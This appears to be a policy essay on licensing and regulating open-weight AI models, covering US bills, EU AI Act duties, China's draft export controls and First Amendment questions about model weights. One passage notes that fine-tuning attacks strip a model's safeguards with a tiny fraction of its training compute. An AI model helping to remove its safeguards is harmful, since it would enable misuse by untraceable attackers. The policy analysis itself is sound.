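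That text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous advice by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same advice. This exclusion would do much to solve the problem of many small steps for information, but it wouldn't settle how to count a model's ability to carry out an attack itself.

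The standard of acceptable risk is weaker. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with both weighed by size and probability. A developer can nearly always describe enormous benefits, and these may go to people other than those in danger. But the text gives the outside assessors a reason to be strict. They need a government licence and lose it if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they reported the fault and the developer ignored their advice.

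The July text would also miss some important open models. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Risk Evaluation Act. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so the total was at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or about a seventh of the threshold. The regulator could raise the FRONTIER threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models became more dangerous.

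Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newer bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would begin only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, then 11 to 14 months before those measures began, anyone could download a model with the hacking abilities that closed models had when the law passed.

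None of the four proposals is law. The original FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on to Trahan's revision, though the two are still talking. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

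Another proposal may matter more because of who is writing it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Their draft would override state AI laws, while none of the three newer bills would displace stronger state laws.

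### What the EU requires before marketing

The EU's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market. Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. Every provider must have technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the EU market.

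Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The provider then has to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life starts with the main pretraining run, so a developer can't put off this work until just before release.

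Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks, normally by the time they market the model. The office does not have to approve the report, so a provider can launch the model before anyone there has read it. The Commission then has to rely on its power to restrict or recall the model after release.

Open-source models have a partial exemption. Their providers don't have to prepare technical documentation, give information to other companies or appoint an EU representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary. The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. This is nearly the opposite of the reported American approach, because the EU reduces paperwork for small open models but still applies safety duties to the most capable ones.

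To qualify, a model's licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely, so publishing the weights is not enough. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that place special limits on large users. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail because it requires big hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot.

Under the guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version as its provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing safeguards takes far less. The longest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so the attacker would have needed about 600 times as much retraining to exceed that threshold.

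When someone removes a model's safeguards, the original provider stays responsible for the original model, but usually nobody has a provider's duties for the modified version. The EU could close part of this gap by giving those duties to anyone who publishes a version of a systemic-risk model with its safeguards deliberately removed, however little computing the removal took. Many of these publishers are anonymous, so the rule would mostly affect companies and the sites that host the files.

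### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

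The weights of a successor to K3 would not be public until Moonshot released them, so the first upload could need a licence if the model used a listed technology. The simpler procedure suggests that the ministry expects to approve most of these releases. But the developer would still need a licence, and would presumably have to wait if the ministry did not answer.

The draft would also put in writing a power that Beijing already has. Webster wrote in August that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and inferred that officials had not seen DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as unacceptable risks. Written rules could make the government's decisions more predictable for developers, but not necessarily safer for other countries. Export controls protect the exporting country's interests, and Beijing may allow the release of a model that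 mainly endangers computers elsewhere.

### Whether weights are protected speech

A licensing requirement in the United States has to comply with the First Amendment. American courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone can hear it. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. An article in Lawfare describes the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program he had written. The department refused, Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both his paper and his source code were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling.

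Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Programmers can read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's answers are poorly understood as communication between humans, though it accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and can qualify for the strongest protection. The government would then need a compelling reason to restrict them and could restrict them no more than necessary.

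The view that the First Amendment doesn't protect weights themselves seems more convincing, but a drafter shouldn't depend on it. Mark and Scher still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint, and they think the amendment probably protects text people produce with a model. Both points support Vagle's advice to build free-speech protections into any licence.

The usual model for those protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. It required the censor to approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it. The censor then had to prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The government could argue for looser rules, because in 2002 the Supreme Court held that permits for park events did not need these procedures when officials granted them without regard to what people would say there. A licence that depends on whether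 a model can break into a network resembles the park permit, while one that depends on what the model can explain about viruses is closer to film censorship.

*Freedman* makes it risky to let an agency stop publication for ever by not answering, but treating silence as consent is dangerous for weights. A drafter could combine a fixed deadline with a court:

1. The developer submits the final weights, and the agency has 60 days to test them, including after adapting them.
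2. The developer may host the model during that time if its hosted safeguards have passed their own tests.
3. If the agency wants to refuse, or needs longer, it must go to court before day 60 with evidence of a specific danger.
4. The court can extend the hold for 30 days while it decides. If the agency hasn't gone to court, the developer may publish on day 61.

The agency would lose if it were merely slow, but not if it had evidence of danger. A dangerous model could still be released if the agency did nothing for two months, so the law should also guarantee funding for testing, perhaps through a fee on the largest developers.

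A weaker legal form, such as a disclosure rule, can still raise constitutional problems. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that states may violate the First Amendment when they force AI companies to disclose information, and California is an early test. Disclosure rules are more likely to survive if they require facts, such as test scores, rather than a company's opinions about its own risks.

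### Large firms, small firms and a safe harbour

Critics fear that licensing will favour the companies that can afford it. OpenAI can hire lawyers and testers for months, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for a decision. Large firms also help write the standards. According to Biometric Update, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has repeatedly warned that the biggest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy.

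The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that its spending thresholds spare smaller developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill's July text, a developer must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit only if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Outside assessment of its risk controls begins at more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

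That answers the complaint about start-ups, but the revenue test works badly for open weights because a developer that gives its models away may spend a lot and earn little. A developer has to meet both conditions, so one that spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion would escape the outside assessment. For published weights, a drafter could replace the revenue test with a cheap screening test of ability and use public money to pay for the full tests when a small developer's model needs them.

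To get more American weights published, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering the leading AI companies something they want: an antitrust safe harbour, a legal assurance that they may cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation without breaking competition law. In return, the companies would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Regular releases would help businesses that now use Chinese models because American open releases are rare and hard to plan around.

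The proposal should be less likely than a licence to face a free-speech challenge, because companies would accept the evaluation voluntarily in exchange for a benefit. A schedule could put pressure on the evaluator to pass the model. The best safeguard is to let a company meet its date with an older or weaker model if the planned one fails, and to have someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluator. Antitrust officials should also limit the cooperation to security, because rivals that meet to discuss theft could easily end up discussing prices. Even a well-designed safe harbour would not constrain developers that don't want one, including those in China.

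Truth on the Market makes a more basic objection, that policy keeps targeting open weights when the problem is conduct. The American case against Moonshot, for example, was about fraudulent API access and smuggled chips, and the government can punish both without restricting what anyone publishes. This argument is right for theft and smuggling, but it is weaker for an attack with a downloaded model, because the attacker may be untraceable.

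### Developers outside the jurisdiction

A US licensing requirement doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory that never applies for a licence. If only American developers have to wait for approval, they could lose customers to foreign models while the danger stays much the same. This is probably the most serious practical objection to licensing, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Governments can reply by regulating access to their markets. The FRONTIER Act's July text covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the EU requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a local representative. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules. He compares a ban on noncompliant models to bans on guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison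 supports having a ban, but the ban would achieve less than the comparison suggests, because one criminal group with a copy could still do great harm.

If a model could cause such harm, the country where its developer is based has to act before publication. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, beginning with talks that were due in September. He argues that exempting open models from American reviews gives away leverage, because the United States can hardly ask China for checks that it doesn't require at home.

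The two governments could begin without a common licence. Each could promise to tell the other, say, 30 days before one of its developers publishes weights that score above an agreed level on a hacking test. Each would keep its power to decide, and software maintainers in both countries would have a month to prepare. Beijing can already make its developers wait that long, but Washington would need a statute because the June order gives it no power to delay a release.
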